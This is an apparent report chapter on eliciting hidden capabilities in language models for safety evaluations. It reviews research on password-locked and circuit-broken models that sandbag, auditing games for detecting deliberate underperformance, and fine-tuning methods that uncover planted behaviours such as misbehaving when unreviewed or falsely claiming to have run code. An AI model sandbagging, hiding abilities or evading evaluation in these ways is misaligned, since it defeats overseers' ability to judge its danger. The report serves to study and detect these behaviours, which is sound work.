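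## Checking the procedure on models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators who have used their whole budget without success don't know q, the probability that their procedure would have brought out the ability if the model had it. They can estimate q by running the same procedure on a model known to have a hidden ability. If the procedure misses that ability too, its failure on the original model is weak evidence that the original model lacks the ability being tested. Laboratories similarly run a new blood test on samples from patients known to have the disease before they trust its negative results.

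Researchers usually make these test models by training a capable model to underperform unless it gets some kind of key. They can then measure the model's score with and without the key, and work out how much of the difference a procedure recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

A model that scores 10% locked, 45% unlocked and 41% after fine-tuning has regained 31 of the 35 points lost to locking, or about 89%. The share can exceed 100% if fine-tuning raises the score more than the key does.

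### Password-locked models

The best-known test models come from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Each had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The table shows the results of fine-tuning them on high-quality demonstrations without using the password.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability | Best result |
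|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B (coding version) | Pythia 1B | Often one | Close to the unlocked score |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B (mathematics version) | Pythia 1B | Often one | Close to the unlocked score |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B (coding version) | Pythia 1B | Often one | Well below the unlocked score |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred | Close to the unlocked score |

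On the three tasks with written answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives a model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. But a budget of one demonstration is larger than it sounds, because the researchers trained on that demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times and kept whichever setting scored best. An evaluator who trained on it once would probably have seen no change. Each run still took only about one GPU-hour, or $2 at the price the Olmo 3 paper assumes.

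Fine-tuning did not fully recover the model's hidden skill at explaining bugs because the demonstrations were worse than the explanations the model could already write. The skill came partly from reinforcement learning, which had made the model's explanations better than the reference answers. When the researchers used their strongest model's answers as demonstrations, fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the skill.

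Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, caused a similar shortfall on other tasks. The locked models ended up scoring higher than Llama but often far below their unlocked scores, however many examples they were trained on. The researchers note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous abilities. More examples of the same quality would not necessarily have helped.

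A model fine-tuned on demonstrations for 512 problems from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra, recovered its ability in the other branches too, even when each branch had its own password. The results on the multiple-choice exam varied more by subject, however.

### Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations

The researchers also tried several kinds of reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can judge answers but can't write good ones. In the simplest, expert iteration, they had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This required 32,000 answers in total, although a single demonstration could often recover the same ability.

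Expert iteration recovered most of the ability in writing code and explaining bugs, as long as the locked model was imitating a reasonably good weak model. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model, Pythia 1B, almost never finds a correct solution. When the researchers had a model imitate a fixed random distribution of tokens, training failed because there were no successes to reinforce.

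A locked model that answers 5% of problems correctly produces about 32 correct answers in every round of 640 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts produces only about three across all 50 rounds. Evaluators can therefore sample a few thousand answers and count the successes before spending money on reinforcement learning. If there are none, a larger training budget may be wasted.

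Poor demonstrations can help reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned some locked models on 16 answers from a model of middling ability before starting reinforcement learning. This often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. It worked best when they stopped fine-tuning earlier than they would have based on the model's test score, probably because longer training taught the locked model to copy the middling model's mistakes. For a task beyond human skill, evaluators might combine the best demonstrations they can write with a reliable way to grade the answers.

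### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Fine-tuning isn't always available, so evaluators need to know what methods that need fewer resources would find. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and activation steering with fine-tuning. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a fixed set of numbers, and leaves the weights unchanged. The team tested these methods on password-locked models and on models that were harder to unlock, made with the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues had tested as a safeguard.

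On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning brought it out in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

The success of prompting is surprising because only text very close to the real password had raised the scores of the earlier password-locked models. Adding up to ten worked examples to a mathematics prompt didn't help, and neither did two simple jailbreaks. But as the earlier researchers point out, such results depend on how well the model was locked as well as on the strength of the method. An evaluator who checks a prompting budget against a weak lock will overestimate q.

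Two later studies used the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and both complicate the ranking of methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracies below for four versions of Mistral. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. The last row shows the paper's own method, which trains only certain attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

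| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

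On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt beat full fine-tuning by about 30 points. This doesn't show that fine-tuning is a poor method in general, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, taken from a set of general-knowledge questions. Evidence from the earlier password-locked models suggests that multiple-choice tasks need a few hundred. Results also varied widely between runs. In another of their experiments, on a model instructed to underperform, full fine-tuning averaged 77% over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points, so a single run could have led to almost any conclusion.

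In the other study, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got steering to work. They measured one number inside the model that differs between its locked and unlocked states, then set it to the unlocked value at a few layers. This recovered 94% to 101% of the ability on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models they had built, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In two of the released Mistral models, it recovered 94% and 99%.

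They also explain why ordinary steering had failed. In one small model, the number was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Raising it barely changed accuracy until it reached about 31, roughly 60% of the way up, and then accuracy rose steeply. An evaluator who gradually increased the steering strength would have seen little change at first and might have stopped just before the ability appeared.

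The method has a serious practical limit, because the evaluator needs examples of the model behaving honestly to know what value to set. Le and colleagues mostly got these examples by using the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Without the password, recovery was only about 28%. Results were also less consistent on code. Recovery was at least 92% on three models that specialise in code, but 39% on a general-purpose one.

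### Why circuit-broken models need more effort

Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's output. Circuit-breaking adds a second round of training that disrupts the internal activity leading to a good answer whenever the password is missing. The ability survives this second round. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, and with the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original. Removing the weights added in the second round restored the ordinary lock.

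Their steering method made the models slightly worse, recovering −11% of the ability. They think this is because the disruption happens again every time the model processes text, so later layers undo whatever an evaluator repairs in earlier ones. Their fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although Hofstätter and colleagues had succeeded with fine-tuning on code. The two teams used different models and tasks, so fine-tuning may still be useful here. But the difference in results suggests that evaluators can't assume that the number of demonstrations that works for one kind of lock will be enough for another.

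Tests on these models also show that multiple-choice scoring can overstate how much of an ability has been recovered. On a released circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% of the ability when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35%. An evaluator who checks a budget with multiple-choice questions could therefore conclude that it is large enough and then miss an ability that requires several pages of working.

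### Models with nothing to hide

A procedure that raises every model's score will pass all of these checks, so evaluators also need test models that have no hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included some. The researchers, from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and the other had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

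In the first phase, the second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled them most, because it often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the underperforming ones. One underperforming model had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

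In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models, and for each test they trained repeatedly on a single correct solution by Claude. This restored the full performance of one underperforming model. Analysis after the game showed that it would have done the same for the other underperforming model, but the team had run out of time to set up training on that model's hacking exercises. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points. In noughts and crosses, most models improved to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves.

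Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the task itself removes this kind of underperformance more reliably than it detects it. Removal may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. But the size of the improvement can be a misleading estimate of how much ability the model was hiding. The model that underperformed on hacking exercises gained about 35 points from the demonstration, whereas the password had raised its score by 13, so the gain would have overstated the hidden ability almost threefold.

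For the model that underperformed only on hacking exercises, the training data had to match the test. Training on other tasks did little for that model, though it helped with the one that underperformed broadly. This is evidence against the hope, from the exchange on Carlsmith's essay, that training away sandbagging on a few abilities would end it on the rest. The earlier success with algebra doesn't contradict this, since the lock in that experiment covered algebra as well as the other branches.

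The game also shows that a few test models can establish little about q. Fine-tuning worked on both underperforming models, but a procedure with a q of only 0.22 would succeed on both about 5% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, two successes therefore rule out only values of q below about 0.22. Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower limit to about 0.74. If a model initially has a 50% chance of having an ability, a failed search lowers that probability to about 44% when q is 0.22 and to about 21% when q is 0.74. Both figures assume that the ability is hidden in the real model in the same way as in the test models.

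### How far a trained lock resembles real latency

That assumption is the weakest part of the check. Researchers hid these abilities with a short period of fine-tuning, so it's not very surprising that another short period can restore them. The locking also prepares a model to show the ability. In the mathematics experiment, the model was trained eight times on good answers to about 5,000 problems, with the password in the prompt. A demonstration without the password only had to extend behaviour the model had already learned.

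A model has had no such practice with an ability that pretraining left hard to reach. Suppose a model read a few dozen papers on an obscure laboratory technique during pretraining, and no later training covered it. The model may contain most of what it needs to plan an experiment, but fine-tuning would have to connect these pieces for the first time. That could take thousands of examples, while a locked model needs only one. The password-lock researchers expect fine-tuning to need more data when a model produces good answers less readily, and they consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about accidental failures.

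They tested part of the objection with very small models (18 million parameters) trained to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some models learned the task before being locked, while others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. If that ratio held for large models, an evaluator who needed 100 demonstrations to unlock a model that was locked after learning a task should allow about 400. But nobody knows whether it does, and even the models locked from the start had plenty of practice giving good answers during training.

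Some locks may be so fragile that almost any training breaks them. In two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score, although these answers contained nothing worth learning. The effect was too small to explain the main results. Still, Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning can erase the behaviour researchers put into a test model, which makes them wrongly believe they have succeeded. Evaluators can guard against this by also training the test model on unrelated text. If that restores the ability too, they need a better test model to assess their fine-tuning budget.

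The way researchers train a test model also affects what they find in it. *The Model Organism Lottery* used seven training methods to build 54 small models with planted behaviours, and reports that the method strongly affects how easily researchers can find such behaviour by examining a model's internals. Similarly, in the steering experiments, Le and colleagues could recover an ability that reinforcement learning had taught a model to withhold, but they needed a different internal direction from the one for a password lock. A direction found in models instructed to underperform recovered roughly none of the ability in password-locked models.

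Deliberate sandbagging is plausibly easier to undo than accidental latency, because a model that withholds a good answer on purpose could probably produce it easily. Roger and Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, make this argument and expect that about 100 ideal demonstrations would usually close 95% of the gap on a task as narrow as school competition mathematics. They see their results as evidence that Carlsmith's hypothesis is roughly right for many tasks in practice. They think it is probably false in general, because reinforcement learning failed when the starting behaviour was bad enough. They add that a model able to influence its own training could defeat the check.

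Evaluators can make the check more demanding by building several test models, each harder to unlock than the last. For the $100 million model, they could hide a harmless skill, such as advanced organic chemistry, in two copies of the model, using a password lock in one and circuit-breaking in the other. A separate team would then try to recover the skill with the same $1,000 and number of demonstrations that the evaluators had used on the dangerous task. If the team recovered 95% of the skill from the first copy and 20% from the second, the evaluators could rule out a simple lock with some confidence, but they would need a bigger budget or different methods to rule out a tougher one.

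Neither copy would reveal much about an ability that pretraining left hard to reach. The password-lock researchers suggest making test models whose good behaviour is something the original model did only occasionally, or something that emerges from combining several simpler skills. These models would be closer to what pretraining produces, and an evaluator should expect them to need considerably more than one demonstration.

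## Telling whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it

Whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters most when the reference actor is the model itself. The difference also affects how easily a danger could spread, because a handful of examples may be enough to bring out a latent ability, whereas someone has to supply the knowledge for a missing one. Scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened, since the $100 million model's rise from 50% to 95% is consistent with either.

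A third possibility is that fine-tuning teaches the model a shortcut that relies on an ability it already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small artificial models whose abilities they knew in advance. One model could already count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. A model can do well on such strings by counting the old letter and adding the fixed difference, but it will fail on ordinary strings, where the difference varies.

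In these experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed the abilities a model started with. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" that adapted an existing ability to the new task, and removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to eliminate the wrapper. Evaluators should therefore test a fine-tuned model on data without any such convenient pattern before they ask whether its ability is old or new.

The number of training examples needed to produce an ability depends on the model, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the model had to learn. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions made small gains or got worse. Perhaps only the largest version had a latent ability to reason,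 or larger models may learn more from each example. The number of examples alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Counting trainable parameters

Training that can change only a few of a model's parameters can't add much information to it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) used this to measure elicitation in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. They trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters, left the rest fixed, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a pretrained model scored 20% and full fine-tuning raised that to 80%, the model would score up to 50% in the first case and 77% in the second.

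A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold instructions for a difficult task, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its other weights. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

The recovered share follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has no step. Suppose such a curve, plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. It would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. There is no obvious parameter count on this curve at which an evaluator could say elicitation ends and teaching begins.

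The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the training method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen2.5 model that initially scored 76% reached 91% when 13 parameters were trained with reinforcement learning, but 83% with supervised fine-tuning. In general, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model tries to reproduce the many incidental details in a written solution, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If evaluators classified an ability as latent only when training 100 or fewer parameters was enough to produce it, the same ability could count as latent under reinforcement learning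 and taught under supervised fine-tuning.

Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that the knowledge was already in the model and training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Part of the 15-point gain may come from the test itself, since another comparison in the paper, which uses a baseline from earlier work, gives the untrained model a score of 88.2%.

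A parameter count is only an upper limit on what training added, because most parameters store less than they could. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters store. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that evaluators train while leaving the original model unchanged. They stored a couple of bits per trainable parameter, and their capacity was "less lawful than parameter counting would predict".

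### Counting bits

It would be better to measure the information itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this from ordinary training records. Its measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the loss on each answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is in bits, so a model that gave the correct answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a model that gave it one eighth has a loss of 3 bits.

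For a training set of n examples:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example before the model trains on it) − n × (final test loss)

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, and they both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The first term is the total length of her messages. The second is the number of bits she would need to send n new answers after training. The difference is the information the model has absorbed from the training data and can use on questions it hasn't seen.

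The table shows two invented cases with eight examples each. The "excess" is the loss minus the final test loss, which is 0.5 bits for model A and 1.5 bits for model B.

| Example | Model A: loss | Model A: excess | Model B: loss | Model B: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
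| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 6.4 |

For model A, EDL is 7 − 4 = 3 bits, all from the first two examples. The model seems to have needed only a hint about which of its abilities to use. For model B, EDL is 18.4 − 12 = 6.4 bits. Every example contributed to that total, and the loss was still falling at the last one.

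Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows, because the totals alone don't show which model was taught. In elicitation it falls from the start, because later examples add little, while in teaching it may rise at first, because each new piece of knowledge makes the rest more useful. With eight examples, model A's EDL is 0.38 bits per example and model B's is 0.8. Suppose both get eight more examples. Model A's losses stay at 0.5, so its EDL is still 3 bits, or 0.19 per example. Model B's losses fall evenly from 1.5 to 0.8, and its final test loss falls to 0.7. Its EDL is now 27.6 − 11.2 = 16.4 bits, or about 1.03 per example.

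A low EDL indicates elicitation only if the model also got much better at the task, because a model that learned nothing has a low EDL too.

### Random labels, stored rules and missing concepts

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to show what EDL measures. In one, each of the n training answers is a coin flip. Each answer takes 1 bit to encode on the first pass, and new answers still take 1 bit after any amount of training, so EDL is n − n = 0. A model that memorises the flips may become overconfident about new ones, which pushes its test loss above 1 bit per answer and makes EDL negative. Evaluators can check their own measurements by shuffling the answers in the training set, which should bring EDL down to around zero.

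Hypothesis collapse is another way to explain how a single example can unlock an ability. Suppose an AI model contains eight possible rules for a task and assigns them equal probability. If each rule gives a different answer to the first question, the correct answer has a probability of one eighth. Seeing that answer provides 3 bits of information and identifies the rule. A yes-or-no answer can also provide 3 bits if only one rule predicts "yes" and "yes" is correct. If four rules predict "yes" and four predict "no", the answer provides 1 bit and leaves four rules. Two more answers that each halve the remaining rules then identify the right one.

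Selecting one rule from eight takes 3 bits however complicated the rule is, even if it is a complete method for planning a chemical synthesis. EDL measures only what the data added, which is what an evaluator looking for latent abilities wants to know.

But the same arithmetic makes it rather unclear what counts as a stored rule. Twenty bits can select one of about a million rules, and with enough candidates, selecting a rule takes as much information as writing one. With a million candidates, it seems odd to say that the model already "had" the rule it ended up with, just as a library of every possible short computer program wouldn't count as already containing next year's software.

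Teaching produces a different pattern when a task requires many separate concepts, with EDL per example rising and then falling as the training set grows. Suppose there are 100 concepts, each training example covers one at random, and learning a concept saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. The model would need about 519 examples on average to see all 100. By Donoway and colleagues' formula, EDL per example is about 0.09 bits after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, when the model has seen roughly 83 of the concepts, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. An evaluator who measured only once and got 0.1 couldn't tell whether the teaching had barely begun or was almost complete, so evaluators need to measure EDL with training sets of several sizes.

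Rare knowledge has little effect on the average loss. A rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of the test questions lowers it by only 0.02 bits. This is a serious problem for safety evaluations if the dangerous knowledge falls in that 1%. A model could learn the one laboratory step it lacked, and its EDL on a broad biology exam would hardly change.

The last of these models concerns format. A fine-tuned model usually learns to write "The answer is" quickly and learns the subject more slowly. The early gain from format makes EDL per example drop at first, as it does in elicitation, even when the model still has to learn the subject from scratch. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

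### EDL on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information when fine-tuning elicited an ability than when it taught one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of a model's ability.

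These comparisons would be circular if researchers had labelled a case "elicitation" because it took few bits. The strongest evidence therefore comes from an experiment in which researchers first trained a skill into the model, so they knew it was present. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in operator notation made later fine-tuning on a related task look like elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. As with password-locked models, though, a recently trained skill may be easier to elicit than one learned in pretraining.

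Donoway and colleagues also found that adapters could absorb less information in elicitation than in teaching before they did worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and about 1 bit or more in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and about a million or more in teaching. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for these values yet.

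EDL depends on the training algorithm, including the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. This is a serious weakness when two laboratories compare results. Suppose someone repeats model A's training at a lower learning rate, and the losses are now 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and then three of 0.5. If repeated passes over the data bring the final test loss to 0.5 as before, EDL is 11.5 − 4 = 7.5 bits. The model, data and final test loss are the same, but EDL has risen from 3 bits to 7.5, which is higher than the 6.4 bits of the model that seemed to be learning from scratch. Evaluators can compare EDL values only if they hold the algorithm fixed, or vary it deliberately and report the range.

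EDL also measures prediction, which isn't quite the same as ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the smaller Qwen models trained on 29 solutions got better at predicting held-out text, but their reasoning scores barely improved or fell. In that case, EDL could record that the models had absorbed information even though they had gained no useful skill. Donoway and colleagues have worked out the measure only for supervised fine-tuning, so evaluators can't yet apply it to an ability they brought out with reinforcement learning.

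### The shortest set of instructions

Parameters, training examples and prompts are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) measures all three in bits. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to that score. The program might add a prompt, fine-tune the model on some examples or install an adapter, and its length includes the compressed prompt, examples or adapter weights. The model itself compresses the text, so examples it already predicts well add few bits.

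Prompts did best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest. Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long.

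Whether the ability was "already there" therefore depends on the score an evaluator requires. Reaching 70% takes less information than a short email contains, but the best program found for reaching 78% was the size of a photograph. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for a principled combination of program length and score at which to call an adaptation superficial. They found none, so they reported the whole curve of length against score.

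The curve also moves as developers train the model further. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than 10,000 bits made very little difference to the score. Some of this change may be due to GSM8K's training problems, which were part of the later training data. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would call the ability latent but might hesitate to say the same of the pretrained model, even though most of both models' arithmetic ability probably came from the same pretraining.

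Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper limit on it. A long program may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that no one has found a shorter one. Claims of inability based on low scores have the same uncertainty. The researchers also count only the length of the finished program, not the cost of finding it. A 545-byte program might take thousands of dollars of compute to find, so a short program doesn't necessarily mean a small elicitation budget.

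### Comparing the model with controls

Another method is to test whether the model learns a task more easily than a similar model known to lack the ability, which avoids relying on absolute numbers. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this on behaviours instead of abilities. All their models were capable of flattering a user or pretending to have run code, and the researchers wanted to know which ones already tended to do so in circumstances an auditor might not think to test.

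The researchers train a random share of the trainable parameters on examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps. They score how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards and divide this by its score after training all the parameters. A model that scores 60 with 5% of the parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained has recovered 0.75 of the full-training score. They repeat this on control models, which don't have the behaviour, and on control behaviours, which the target model isn't known to have.

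The first experiments used five models built to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody was reviewing the answers, and five matching controls that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 answers for each model, did not distinguish the two groups, but limited-parameter fine-tuning did. The table gives the main fine-tuning results.

| Model and behaviour | Compared with | Result |
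|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B models with planted behaviours | Matching models without them | Largest differences at 3–10% of parameters for most behaviours, and at 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven models from AuditBench, an independent set with planted behaviours | The original Qwen3-14B | Clearest differences at 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B, expressing distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | With 15–25%, Gemma matched its fully trained level and the other two didn't |
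| Gemma 3 27B, expressing distress | Answering in Greek; mentioning birds in almost every sentence | 5% was enough for distress, and the other two needed at least 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, claiming to have run code | Lashing out at the user; recommending hard drugs | At 5%, it recovered 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two |

The share of parameters trained has to be in the right range. If it is too small, no model learns anything, and if all the parameters are trained, the controls learn the behaviour too and the difference disappears. Very large fine-tuning budgets probably hide differences between models in the same way.

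The Gemma experiment is the best evidence for the method because the researchers used both kinds of control. Comparing distress only with Greek and birds wouldn't have ruled out that distress is easier for any model to learn, and comparing Gemma only with other models wouldn't have ruled out that Gemma learns faster in general. But the other models learned distress less easily than Gemma did, and Gemma learned Greek less easily than distress, so neither explanation accounts for both results.

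Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They chose the seven AuditBench models partly because these showed their behaviours clearly, which probably made the test easier. An auditor must also suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly, since the AuditBench experiments used examples of related behaviours, but nobody has established how close they need to be. The method was not perfect even on the planted behaviours. When the researchers trained each of the five models on all five behaviours, four learned their own most readily, but none learned laziness well, including the model built to be lazy.

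The runs are cheap, at least for small models. The 993 runs on the planted behaviours took 291 GPU-hours, or about 18 minutes each. At the GPU-hour price the Olmo 3 paper assumes, each run cost roughly 60 cents.

Using this approach for abilities would require controls that lack the relevant knowledge. The models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without documents on dangerous biology would be suitable, because they otherwise match the unfiltered ones. Most developers won't pretrain a second $100 million model as a control, but they could pretrain a much smaller pair, or compare the dangerous task with harmless tasks of similar difficulty that were almost certainly absent from the model's pretraining data, such as questions about an invented field of science. If the model needed as much fine-tuning for a virology exam as for the invented subject, it probably had little knowledge of virology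 beforehand.

### Whether there is a sharp line

Researchers disagree about whether elicitation and teaching are distinct processes or two ends of a scale. Donoway and colleagues lean towards distinct processes. In their results, EDL per example changes differently in the two cases as the data grows, and adapters reach their limits at information levels about 100 times apart. Teaching a skill in advance moves a task from one pattern to the other.

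That last result can also support the idea of a scale. The preparation reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 in some cases and 100 in others, and a model with half the preparation would presumably fall between an unprepared model and a fully prepared one. The logistic curve for trained parameters and the length-and-score curves of Vergara-Browne and colleagues are also smooth, although a smooth average can hide sharp changes in individual skills.

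Another way to investigate this is to train a model without correct answers. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a pretrained model guesses the answers to some questions, uses those guesses as worked examples for the next round, and keeps its answers logically consistent. Because the model is never given the correct answers, it seems unlikely to learn new facts this way. Fine-tuning on its own answers produced 91% to 99% of the improvement that fine-tuning on correct answers did, with training sets of about 2,000 examples. This suggests that most of the improvement from correct answers came from eliciting abilities the model already had.

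The result didn't hold with about 30,000 examples, because the models trained on correct answers kept improving and the others improved less. One explanation is that the same kind of training mostly reveals abilities at first and teaches more as the data grows. Another is that correct answers are better at bringing out the last part of a latent ability. The same post warns that its datasets were favourable, with balanced answers and no feature more conspicuous than the truth for the model to learn instead, and that the methods do significantly worse in realistic settings.

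A mixture of the two processes would explain most of these findings. In the task with 100 concepts, suppose the model already knows 95, so fine-tuning has to teach the other five and supply the 3 bits needed to select the right rule. EDL per example would fall throughout training, from about 0.15 bits after 20 examples to 0.03 after 179 and 0.01 after 1,000. That is the pattern for elicitation, even though training also taught the model five concepts. If 50 concepts were missing, EDL per example would rise for a while before falling.

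So the two processes appear to be different, but a fine-tuning run can combine them in any proportion, and none of the measures has a natural cutoff between "mostly revealed" and "mostly taught". A verdict about the whole task can also be wrong about its most dangerous steps. If the five missing concepts are the steps that make a virus more dangerous, the model lacked the dangerous ability before fine-tuning, but a reader of the overall curve would conclude that it already had it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by splitting the task into steps and running the comparison separately on the most dangerous ones.

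## Turning a failed test into a stated verdict

When a model still fails after evaluators have used up their budget, they have to report the result to someone who will act on it. They can state that a particular kind of actor, putting in a stated amount of effort, would probably not get a dangerous score out of the model. Reporting only that the model failed the tests would be true but would give an official little help in deciding whether to allow a release, and saying that the model cannot do the task would claim too much. The statement has to include a margin for methods the evaluators didn't try, and a date or event after which nobody should rely on it.

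### What the rules require

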